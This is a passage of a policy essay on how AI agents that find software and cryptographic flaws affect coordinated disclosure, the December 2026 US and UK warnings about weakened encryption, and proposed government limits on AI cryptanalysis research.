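Publishing the code does not guarantee that defenders will use it, either. DARPA and its partner agency for health research offered the teams $1.4 million in prizes to fit their systems into software for critical infrastructure. The company in the earlier example, with its 3,000 dental practices and a single programmer, would probably need that kind of help before the published code benefited its patients. Independent researchers, though, can often benefit immediately. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of the contest, used interviews, the finalists' source code and records of their runs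 to analyse the results in more detail than the scoreboard allowed.

Finally, a group can require people to request its agent, and check who they are before deciding whether to share it. This suits software that only a few dozen researchers need. But a university laboratory would face the same problems of fairness and false identities as a larger trusted-access programme, with far fewer staff to handle them. As the stolen copies of Cobalt Strike show, the group also cannot prevent an approved user from passing the files on. It could keep more control by running the agent on its own computers and letting approved researchers submit ciphers to test, though they would then have to trust the group with unpublished designs.

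## Deciding what to disclose about the flaws an agent finds

A developer that keeps its agent private still has to decide what to do with the flaws the agent finds. For ordinary software, security researchers have a settled practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. Agents make this practice harder to follow because they find flaws faster than people can fix them. The practice hardly applies to weaknesses in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme.

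### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Suppose an outside researcher's agent finds the missing access check in the dental booking program. The researcher reproduces the flaw to make sure it is real, judges how serious it is and checks that nobody has already fixed it. The researcher then reports the flaw privately to the company, with a deadline for fixing it. The company writes a patch, tests it and sends it to the dental practices. The researcher publishes the details once the practices have had time to install the patch, or when the deadline passes without a patch.

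The deadline gives a slow company a reason to act and lets users eventually learn of the danger if the company does nothing. Anthropic follows the industry's convention of publishing 90 days after discovery. If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic publishes about 45 days after the patch. So if the booking company released its patch on day 10, the details would come out around day 55. OpenAI's June 2025 disclosure policy set no default deadline, which is easier on overworked volunteers but puts less pressure on a negligent company.

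An AI company can disclose the details of a flaw in stages, as Anthropic chose to do with one in the encryption library wolfSSL. Mythos Preview had built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. In May 2026, after the maintainers had patched the flaw, Anthropic described what the exploit could do and promised the technical analysis in the following weeks. Users could learn why the update mattered before attackers had a full explanation of the flaw.

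### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Each step of this procedure takes people's time. Six outside security firms check most of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview reports in open-source software. The checks matter because maintainers were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. But checking and reporting also delay fixes: in May 2026, Anthropic had confirmed 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported, so maintainers could not start fixing them. Some maintainers asked for unchecked reports, which reach them sooner but leave them to do the checking.

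The next bottleneck is the maintainer's time. Suppose a volunteer has six hours a week for security work and each report takes four hours to check, fix and test. The volunteer can deal with 19 reports in 90 days. If an agent's owner sends 60 at once, 41 flaws are still unfixed at the 90-day deadline. Publishing them would expose users because the volunteer lacked time, but waiting would leave users exposed to anyone whose agent finds the same flaws. The owner can help by sending the worst flaws first and including a draft patch with each report.

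Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, well within the 90-day deadline, but that average can include only flaws that have been patched. About 970 of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May 22 still had no known fix more than five months later. A strict 90-day rule would have allowed Anthropic to publish the details of all of them.

The 45-day wait after a patch delays the explanation of the flaw, but an agent can sometimes use the patch itself to build an exploit within hours. Of the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had patched by May, ten had no public advisory, so some users may not have known that the update was urgent. It would be better to announce immediately that an update is urgent and withhold only the technical explanation.

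Installing patches in a hurry is risky because a patch can break something that worked before. Administrators normally test patches first, but they now have many more to test. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its own numbers to keep rising. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the US National Security Agency (NSA) to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. Other large outages that month had different or unknown causes, so the NSA outage is evidence of the risk but not of how common such failures are.

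### Why design flaws in cryptography fit this procedure badly

When a flaw is in a scheme's mathematics, no single maintainer can fix it, because browser makers, banks, phone manufacturers and chip designers have all built the scheme into their own products. NIST can withdraw a standard, but it cannot update those products. A researcher would have to warn thousands of organisations to get the scheme replaced, and a secret shared that widely would soon leak. The researcher could not warn ordinary users privately at all.

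Replacement also takes far longer than 90 days. An executive order of June 22, 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The most important systems must switch their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told agencies how to carry out the order. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, which was still four years away in December 2026. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what their models found, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems.

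Some of the work can go faster. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. People whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. However, that figure covers encrypted traffic, so we can learn little from it about the signatures that prove who made a piece of software, or about equipment that nobody updates. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) therefore advises organisations to prepare for replacing algorithms as part of the current migration.

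A warning can also give attackers a clue, much as a patch does. If a government suddenly told everyone to abandon one scheme, attackers would know where to look while most users still depended on it.

### How Anthropic disclosed the HAWK, AES and lattice results

Anthropic consulted cryptographers before publishing its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES in July 2026. Full publication was an easy choice because HAWK was not in use and nobody could run the attack on AES. HAWK's designers could respond on their own, and they withdrew the scheme the next day.

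The lattice findings were harder to handle because they concerned the standards organisations were moving to. In November 2026, Anthropic privately shared them with several cryptographers and the US government. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes what followed. On November 26, *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. A cryptic post on X then pointed readers to the new website of CIRG, the panel of outside cryptographers, which promised a statement. Many people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe.

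*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes further rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. A positive answer could undermine most public-key cryptography, but only if it came with a method fast enough to use. CIRG's assessment, published alongside Anthropic's papers on November 30, found no practical threat to the standards.

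Knodel concludes that commentators should have waited for the disclosure, and that responsible communication sometimes means saying nothing yet. This is good advice for anyone who would otherwise guess. But journalists could not have known that the lattice papers would prove harmless in practice, and two days later the US government issued a warning about systems already in use. CIRG might have caused less alarm if it had introduced itself months earlier, when it had no finding to assess.

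### What is known about the weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, US officials issued two notices that seemed to disagree. In the first, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In the second, the NSA alone warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" and urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

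Both notices can be right, because a weakness that nobody can use against bank customers today could still expose military secrets later, once adversaries can decrypt the traffic they are already recording.

The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used by websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies. As Matishak and Martin point out, the agency did not say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods, and none is currently approved for US national security systems. A method's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that the discoveries affect it.

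Britain gave the first outside confirmation on December 3. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid and said it was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment.

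Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that the US warning referred to their findings. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The press has gone further, relying on unnamed sources. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 3, in which two people familiar with the matter said the research had not broken RSA with 2048-bit keys. On December 7, the New York Times reported that the weakness concerned elliptic curve cryptography, a family of public-key schemes that protects web browsing, messaging and cryptocurrency wallets. The Portuguese version of that report, Volz and Savage's *NSA teme que IA coloque em risco um dos pilares da segurança* (2026), describes concern within the Trump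 administration. Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (2026) summarises the main claims of the New York Times report.

The table keeps these accounts apart.

| Question | US government and the two companies | British officials | Press, from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Referred the question to the NSA | Anthropic by October 2026, OpenAI in November |
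| What does it affect? | Some cryptography in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | Algorithms in use, not named | A weaker version of elliptic curve cryptography, not RSA-2048 |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Not stated | Declined to say | No |
| How urgent is it? | No immediate threat to the public | No immediate threat, and criminals are unlikely to be able to use it | Severity unknown |

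The two press reports are compatible, because RSA and elliptic curves rely on different mathematical problems, but the official statements confirm neither. The New York Times also reports that OpenAI replicated Anthropic's finding, whereas the companies say they made their discoveries separately. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI reached the same result without seeing Anthropic's work. Whether OpenAI made the discovery independently matters for judging how long such a secret can last, but the companies have not given the dates that would settle the question.

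### Full publication, a warning or secrecy

Publishing everything gives all defenders the same information. Engineers can see which systems to replace first, and outside cryptographers can check whether the attack works. As with publishing an attack tool, the risk is small for a candidate such as HAWK but large for a widely used scheme, which attackers could exploit years before most users had replaced it.

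Partial publication has worked when a few organisations could fix the problem themselves. In 2008, researchers exploited weaknesses in the hash function MD5 to create a false certificate authority, which could have certified fake copies of almost any website. They warned browser makers beforehand and held back important details of their method when they announced the result. The company whose certificates they had exploited stopped using MD5 to sign them within hours. Most design flaws are harder to fix, but here certificate companies could stop issuing the dangerous certificates without waiting for every user to act.

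Complete secrecy avoids giving attackers any hint, but defenders then have no reason to hurry. It also fails badly if the secret leaks. The NSA kept a serious Windows flaw secret for years and used it for spying. After losing control of its exploit, known as EternalBlue, it told Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. An anonymous group published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Many organisations had still not installed the patch. For a broken cryptographic standard, there might be no quick patch.

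Agents also make it harder to keep a discovery secret, because a rival may find the same weakness independently. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". If the reported dates are right and OpenAI worked without Anthropic's result, its search succeeded within a month or so of Anthropic's. This would be only one case, and the two companies have similarly strong models, but it would suggest planning for a discovery to stay secret for only months.

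A warning without detail gives organisations a reason to act without revealing how the attack works. But even knowing that a weakness exists helps an attacker, who then has a much better reason to continue a search that seems to be failing. Anthropic's AES attack, for example, came only after a researcher insisted that the model keep looking.

A warning was probably the best choice for the December weaknesses. Silence would have let organisations treat their migration as a distant problem about quantum computers. Whitehouse said some of them saw Britain's deadlines as more optional than the agency intended. Full publication would have been reckless if the attack is practical, as the press reports suggest it might be.

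There is less reason to withhold the affected scheme's name than to withhold the method. Most organisations can start moving to post-quantum standards without knowing the name, since those standards replace both RSA and elliptic curves. But an organisation that cannot move everything at once needs to know what to move first. The NSA helps a little in its guidance by suggesting RSA with 3072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch. Withholding the name protects less as press reports accumulate, although official confirmation would still save an attacker from searching in the wrong place.

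The warning also has no equivalent of the 90-day deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when or under what conditions they will publish more. They could promise to review the decision every six months, or to release the details once a stated share of important systems has moved. Either promise would reassure outsiders that withholding the details was temporary, and the second would also give organisations a reason to move sooner.

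### What a vague warning does to markets

Investors reacted before anyone had said which systems were weak. Bitcoin uses elliptic curve signatures to prove that a coin's owner has authorised a payment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* on December 3 that its price had fallen to a two-year low. Shares in security companies rose sharply over the same days. In Constantin's article, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda took the NSA's guidance as a sign that someone may have broken 256-bit elliptic curves.

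Some headlines also went beyond the official statements. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) appeared the day after the warning, although the agency had not called any algorithm broken. Caputo and colleagues describe the joint statement of December 5 as part of a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of mixed messages. A US official told them, "Bank accounts are not being drained." Bitcoin rose about 3% that day, from roughly $43,300 to $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

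More detail would not necessarily have prevented the losses. Naming the weak scheme would have reassured everyone who did not use it, but it could have caused a worse panic among those who did. When a disclosure is vague, though, the few people who know which scheme is weak could make money by betting against the assets that depend on it. The companies' restrictions on who sees the findings therefore protect investors as well as users.

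The confusion of December 2 was easier to avoid. The agencies could have issued one notice explaining why the discovery was urgent for military networks but much less so for a family's bank account. Whitehouse gave roughly that explanation a day later, telling people not to worry about their bank accounts.

### Who gets to know

The US government knows what the companies found, and the British government knows at least some of it. Other governments may have had private briefings, but their citizens can't tell. Businesses and hospitals in those countries use the same cryptography but have much less information for deciding what to replace. They can follow the public advice to adopt post-quantum standards, but they have to trust the people giving it.

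Many cryptographers find it hard to trust the NSA, which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. In *The Internet Needs New Locks. Don't Let NSA Pick Them*, Soghoian (2026) accuses the agency of concealing known weaknesses and planting others. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that NIST adopted as a standard in 2006. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after press reports based on documents Edward Snowden leaked said the NSA had deliberately weakened it.

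This history is a good reason to seek advice from more than one source, but it is much weaker evidence that the December warning is misleading. The NSA is telling people to stop using the affected cryptography, which an agency that only wanted to exploit the weakness would be unlikely to do. Soghoian's more specific complaint is that the agency's preferred replacements are often not the safest available. An organisation can act on the warning and still choose the stronger options that independent cryptographers recommend.

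NIST would be a more natural source of public advice than the NSA because it is responsible for civilian standards. Soghoian, a board member of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, complains in the foundation's *Silence at NIST, panic on X* that NIST has said very little and that the experts who could explain the situation are staying quiet. As a result, the NSA has been the most useful public source of technical information, despite its reputation. NIST could help without revealing the weakness, for instance by publishing the order in which ordinary organisations should replace their systems.

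### Proving that a weakness is real without revealing it

Outsiders currently have to take the December findings largely on trust, though the evidence for them is fairly good. Two competing companies say they found weaknesses separately, and both are speeding up an expensive migration of their own systems. Whitehouse called the discovery valid, but Martin, who reported on the briefing, does not explain how the NCSC established this, so Britain may have relied on American work.

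If an attack is fast enough to run, its discoverer can prove that it works without publishing the method. Suppose a company says it can forge signatures under some scheme. An independent cryptographer creates a new key pair, keeps the private key, and sends the company the public key and a message to sign. If the company returns a signature, anyone can check that it is valid without learning how the company produced it. The published primes in the RSA factoring records serve the same purpose.

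Researchers have warned the public about a flaw by publishing a demonstration of it. In 2017, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files that had the same fingerprint under the SHA-1 hash function, which was still in use. Anyone could confirm the collision, but the team held back its code for 90 days. Cryptographers had been warning about SHA-1 since 2005, so many users had already begun to stop using it.

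A plain demonstration reveals which scheme is weak. In principle, the company could hide this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Independent cryptographers could create fresh keys under ten widely used schemes, and the company could then prove that it had recovered at least one of the secret keys without showing which. The proof would have to rely on cryptography that the discovery did not affect, and people would have to believe beforehand that all ten schemes were secure. Attackers would still learn that at least one of the ten was weak.

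None of this works for a theoretical attack, which experts have to check by reading the reasoning. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but even a correct proof may not settle what the attack means in practice, as Knodel points out about the lattice papers. People still have to work out whether it threatens a real system. CIRG did that before publication, and the public learned much more from its verdict than it could have from the proof alone.

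Anthropic and OpenAI could ask a similar panel to examine the December findings in confidence. Each extra reader would slightly increase the chance of a leak, so the panel should be small. It could report how strong the evidence is and how quickly different kinds of organisation need to act, without naming the scheme. If its members came from several countries, governments outside the classified channels would also get an assessment from people they had reason to trust.

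## What governments require and propose

So far, AI companies have made most release decisions themselves. Existing laws require them to explain how they manage risk and to report some failures, but no law requires official approval before a release. In December 2026, the debate in Washington turned to whether private companies should be searching for new attacks on cryptography at all, a question that no AI law covers.

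### What existing laws require

Three laws impose duties on developers whose models could cause serious harm through hacking. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Main duties | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None |
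| European Union's AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No prior approval, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in a framework how they weigh catastrophic risks when deciding whether to release a model. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its framework, but the developer writes the framework itself. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that takes effect in January omits that ban.

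SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the law may not cover even a very large attack if a criminal directs it. OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Medicare breach under SB 53 either, since nobody was hurt.

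The EU's law goes furthest. Developers can comply with it by following a code of practice, which lists offensive hacking among four risks they must assess. But none of the three laws specifies who should get access to a restricted model, what a public model must refuse, or whether a developer may publish a model's weights.

### How Washington has held back models without a licensing law

The US government has nevertheless influenced releases. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, describes two cases. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to give only government-vetted partners early access to GPT-5.6. Both restrictions had eased by early July.

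An executive order in June had set up a voluntary review of new models before release but avoided creating a licensing requirement. According to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market and turned to export controls only when it refused. Smith thought the government was right to act on an urgent security risk but had only one legal tool available. Legal experts doubted that this use of export law would have survived a court challenge.

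The review may also be stricter than the public knows. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models closely and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei doesn't name the models or give the criteria for these decisions, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews prevented any harm. Companies also cannot plan for the review without published criteria.

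### What the NSA was reported to be weighing

VandeHei says that in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

Most of what is known about the NSA's plans comes from a Reuters report of December 6, 2026, which relies on two unnamed people. Geo News reprinted the report as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

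| Measure | What Reuters reported | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in AI cryptanalysis | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at the NSA's request | Under way, though VandeHei was unsure that every company had complied |
| Security clearances | People in the AI industry would need one for sensitive cryptography work | Under consideration |
| Early access to discoveries | The NSA would get a first look at significant findings | Under consideration |
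| Limits on commercial users | Customers would find it harder to use AI to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms | Under consideration, though Anthropic adopted its own limits on December 8 |

Grubbs cites a December 4 Financial Times report saying the NSA wanted the companies to confine any further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. Reuters found that the NSA had shared proposed rules with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

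Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive that would cut off academics and leave the work to researchers the NSA approves. It also points out that the NSA's legal authority for such restrictions is unclear. Reuters' account is more cautious and better sourced.

The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). But DiMolfetta notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA could believe that a pause in one field does not slow AI as a whole, so its statement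 is weak evidence against the reports.

### Why Altman and Microsoft support government control

OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast released on December 6 that the government was right to decide how companies conduct this research and "who sees what when". He called encryption a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*, also reports that Altman expects this to require "a new level of closeness in partnership" between government and companies. His argument is reasonable for a finding that could expose military secrets, but such a partnership would include OpenAI and probably leave out university laboratories.

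On December 8, Microsoft's Smith called for five steps: legal limits on the most dangerous AI abilities, government testing before release, identity checks on cloud customers, better incident response and international cooperation (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*). He wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt a dangerous release. He would also bar private companies from using AI for applications designed to break encryption, and from letting AI build ever more capable AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight.

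Smith's best argument is that companies cannot solve this problem individually. Sataua (2026), in *Microsoft's president compares AI's most dangerous capabilities to nuclear power*, quotes him as saying that even the most safety-minded laboratories "keep rushing forward" because they fear falling behind competitors. A legal limit would bind those competitors too, at least within one country. Smith cites nuclear power as a precedent, where private companies may generate electricity but may not own the fuel used in nuclear submarines. Governments keep the most advanced research in national laboratories and release the technology for commercial use as they come to understand its safety.

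The comparison is weaker for cryptanalysis because submarine fuel is a scarce material that inspectors can weigh and guards can lock up, whereas an attack on a cipher is information that can be emailed. The phrase "designed to break encryption" is also hard to apply to a general model, such as the one that attacked HAWK using software that a researcher had set up. The ban would miss such models if read narrowly and could cover any model that is good at mathematics if read broadly.

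Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), the white paper published with Smith's post, is more tentative. It calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous abilities off limits. Governments would first ask for information, tests and safeguards, and could later restrict computing power or allow "stronger public control". This gradual approach is easier to defend than an immediate ban because governments could match restrictions to test results.

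Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from government testing before release, to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet. This would leave a large gap, because an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can match a restricted one within months, and nobody can recall its weights.

### The case against restricting research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, welcomes caution in disclosing discoveries and closer work with national security agencies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She opposes slowing discovery itself, as a pause would, because people can trust a scheme only after it has withstood serious attempts to break it. She also thinks AI could help establish the minimum effort needed to break a scheme. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the research she defends would also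 expose those products to more attacks.

The best argument for stopping the research is that someone may steal a dangerous discovery even if nobody publishes it. The leaked access to Mythos Preview gave officials some reason to worry about this. Goldwasser answers that adversaries can make the same discoveries themselves. Better security at the laboratories would also reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research.

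In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that restrictions would leave Americans more exposed because fewer people would look for flaws. He cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. This is good evidence that outsiders catch mistakes that government experts miss, but the device was new and few people used it, so publishing the flaw put few users at risk.

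Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that restrictions would give the NSA the control over academic cryptography that it has sought for half a century. He expects the immediate harm to universities to look trivial, since cryptographers can go back to pen and paper, but he expects greater harm later as promising students choose to study in other countries. The government could make exceptions for universities, but the reported clearance rule would make this difficult because American AI companies and universities both rely heavily on foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

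The pause also reduces the companies' lead over Chinese developers. It had reportedly lasted nearly two months at Anthropic, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By that measure, Anthropic would have lost about two-thirds of its lead. That probably overstates the loss, because the reported pause covers cryptography research and general models can keep improving. A company that resumed the work later would have a stronger model to help it catch up.

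### When a pause would protect people

Much of the disagreement depends on whether more research would change what defenders do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing a scheme takes 36 months from the first public warning, and that a foreign group will find a practical attack in month 12 whatever American companies do. Suppose also that if an American company finds the attack at the start, there is a 20% chance that spies steal it a month later.

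| What happens | How long attackers can use the attack |
|---|---|
| Research continues and leads to a warning at the start | 24 months, or 35 if spies steal the attack |
| Research pauses and the warning comes in month 24 | 48 months |
| Research pauses, but organisations get a warning at the start anyway | 24 months |

With research, the average exposure is about 26 months. A pause is therefore slightly better if organisations already know they must move, and much worse if they would learn that only from the research.

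The third row is now the closest match for the older public-key schemes, because the NSA has already told organisations to move away from them. Finding more attacks on those schemes might help an organisation decide what to replace first, but each attack would be another secret that could be stolen. The second row is a closer match for the post-quantum replacements, because everyone would benefit from learning of a practical flaw in ML-KEM before finishing an expensive migration. A sensible rule would therefore leave research on the replacements as open as possible. It is unclear from the published reports whether the NSA's proposals make this distinction, and Anthropic's own rules restrict attacks on both.

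### Three earlier attempts at control

The US government has tried to control cryptography and hacking tools before, and each time it got less control than it sought.

The first dispute was over academic research. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, then lifted it after protests. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, that the NSA would pay for part of his research. Adleman objected, and the foundation paid instead. A panel of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Some authors took part, but the practice faded and open research grew. In 2003 the NSA approved AES, a cipher designed by two Belgian cryptographers, for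 protecting classified information.

Restrictions on cryptographic research would be easier to enforce now than in 1981, at least against people who depend on American models. A cryptographer could ignore the NSA then because the work needed little more than paper and a computer. Today a few companies control the strongest agents, so a request to those companies can stop research before anyone writes a paper.

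In the early 1990s, the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. He sued in 1995, in *Bernstein v. United States*. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution, and an appeals panel upheld the decision two to one in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case never produced a final appeals ruling. In 2000, however, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code.

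These cases would help a cryptographer if the government banned them from publishing an attack. They would help a customer less if an AI company refused their request, because the Constitution limits the government, and a company can choose what to sell. It is also unclear whether model weights count as speech, since nobody reads them to learn an idea. Courts have also allowed limits on code because of what it does. In 2001, an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. An informal request from the NSA is even harder to challenge than a written rule, because the researcher may never see the request.

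The export rules of the 1990s also did lasting damage by pushing American companies to support deliberately short keys for foreign customers. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted such keys, which let attackers break the encryption between modern browsers and those sites.

The third dispute was over hacking tools. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls, added controls on systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software". They mainly wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the controls in 2015, security researchers warned that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign maintainer. Google said it could need tens of thousands of licences. The government withdrew the proposal,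 and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks from the controls. The US rule took effect in March 2022.

Drafters can learn from Wassenaar's first wording, which covered defenders' daily work as well as the spyware trade. Wassenaar is less useful as a guide to controlling agents. Its controls cover tools specially designed for intrusion, whereas a general model becomes an attack tool only when someone uses it as one. They also exempt software that is already public, which would include most published agents. China, the source of the leading open-weight models, is not a member.

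### An agency that protects systems and breaks into them

Early access would create a conflict between the NSA's defensive and intelligence work. Suppose a company reports that it can forge signatures under a scheme that banks in fifty countries use. The agency's defensive staff would want the banks to replace the scheme, while its intelligence staff could use the attack until the banks found out. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes the security researcher Christopher Soghoian as saying "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield" making the NSA's decisions.

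The agency has sometimes been both at once. In the 1970s, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the predecessor of AES. IBM's designers had found a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built the cipher to resist it. The NSA already knew the attack and asked them to keep it secret, which protected DES but left other designers' ciphers exposed. The NSA also persuaded IBM to accept a key of only 56 bits. In 1998, a civil liberties group built a machine that found such a key in less than three days. This history and that of Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number standard described earlier, are good evidence that outsiders cannot take the agency's advice on trust.

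The recent evidence is more favourable to the NSA. VandeHei reports that the agency issued its December warning sooner than even the companies expected, and argues that no other federal agency has the staff and skill to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency. That probably understates CAISI's abilities. CAISI has tested Anthropic's safeguards and Chinese models, though it lacks the NSA's experience in breaking codes.

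The government could use that experience without giving the NSA sole control of a discovery. It could require companies to tell NIST and CAISI at the same time as the NSA, and set a date by which officials must warn the public or explain to an independent reviewer why they have not. Several US agencies already decide together whether to disclose software flaws that the government finds. But that process was designed mainly for flaws that a maintainer can patch, so a broken standard would need longer deadlines.

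### Whether national limits can work

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. The Tsinghua group's work supports this. The group published its thirteen results and an early version of its agent software on November 20, 2026, while Anthropic and Google had reportedly paused their cryptography research. But those results threaten no standard in use, and the December weaknesses came from unreleased American models. A national limit can therefore still delay the strongest work as long as American models stay ahead.

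A government now seems very unlikely to keep a mathematical discovery secret for sixteen years, because the December discoveries were reportedly made about a month apart. Secrets could last for years in the 1970s, when few people were searching and they had to work without AI. IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. A British intelligence mathematician invented a scheme equivalent to RSA in 1973, four years before its public inventors did.

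In a white paper, Microsoft proposes identity checks on cloud customers who buy computing on the scale used for frontier models or who get extra access to high-risk abilities. The checks could help governments notice a hostile search, but only a large one. The HAWK attack and the Tsinghua group's attacks needed far less computing, and a foreign group could run a search of their size on an open-weight model without contacting an American company.

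An international agreement would be hard to enforce because inspectors cannot easily tell whether a data centre is testing a cipher or designing a drug. Governments might still agree to warn one another about weaknesses in shared standards, since China's banks and hospitals also need secure encryption. But each government would be reluctant to share an attack that its own spies could use.

Limits can also encourage other countries to build models that Washington cannot control. Nolan reports that after the export controls of June 2026, European politicians called for less dependence on American technology, and Canada's prime minister described the episode as a lesson in relying too heavily on a few suppliers. Smith thinks they mistook an attempt to withdraw the model from everyone for an attack on foreign users. But he warned that foreign customers would not buy American services unless they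 were confident that supply would continue.
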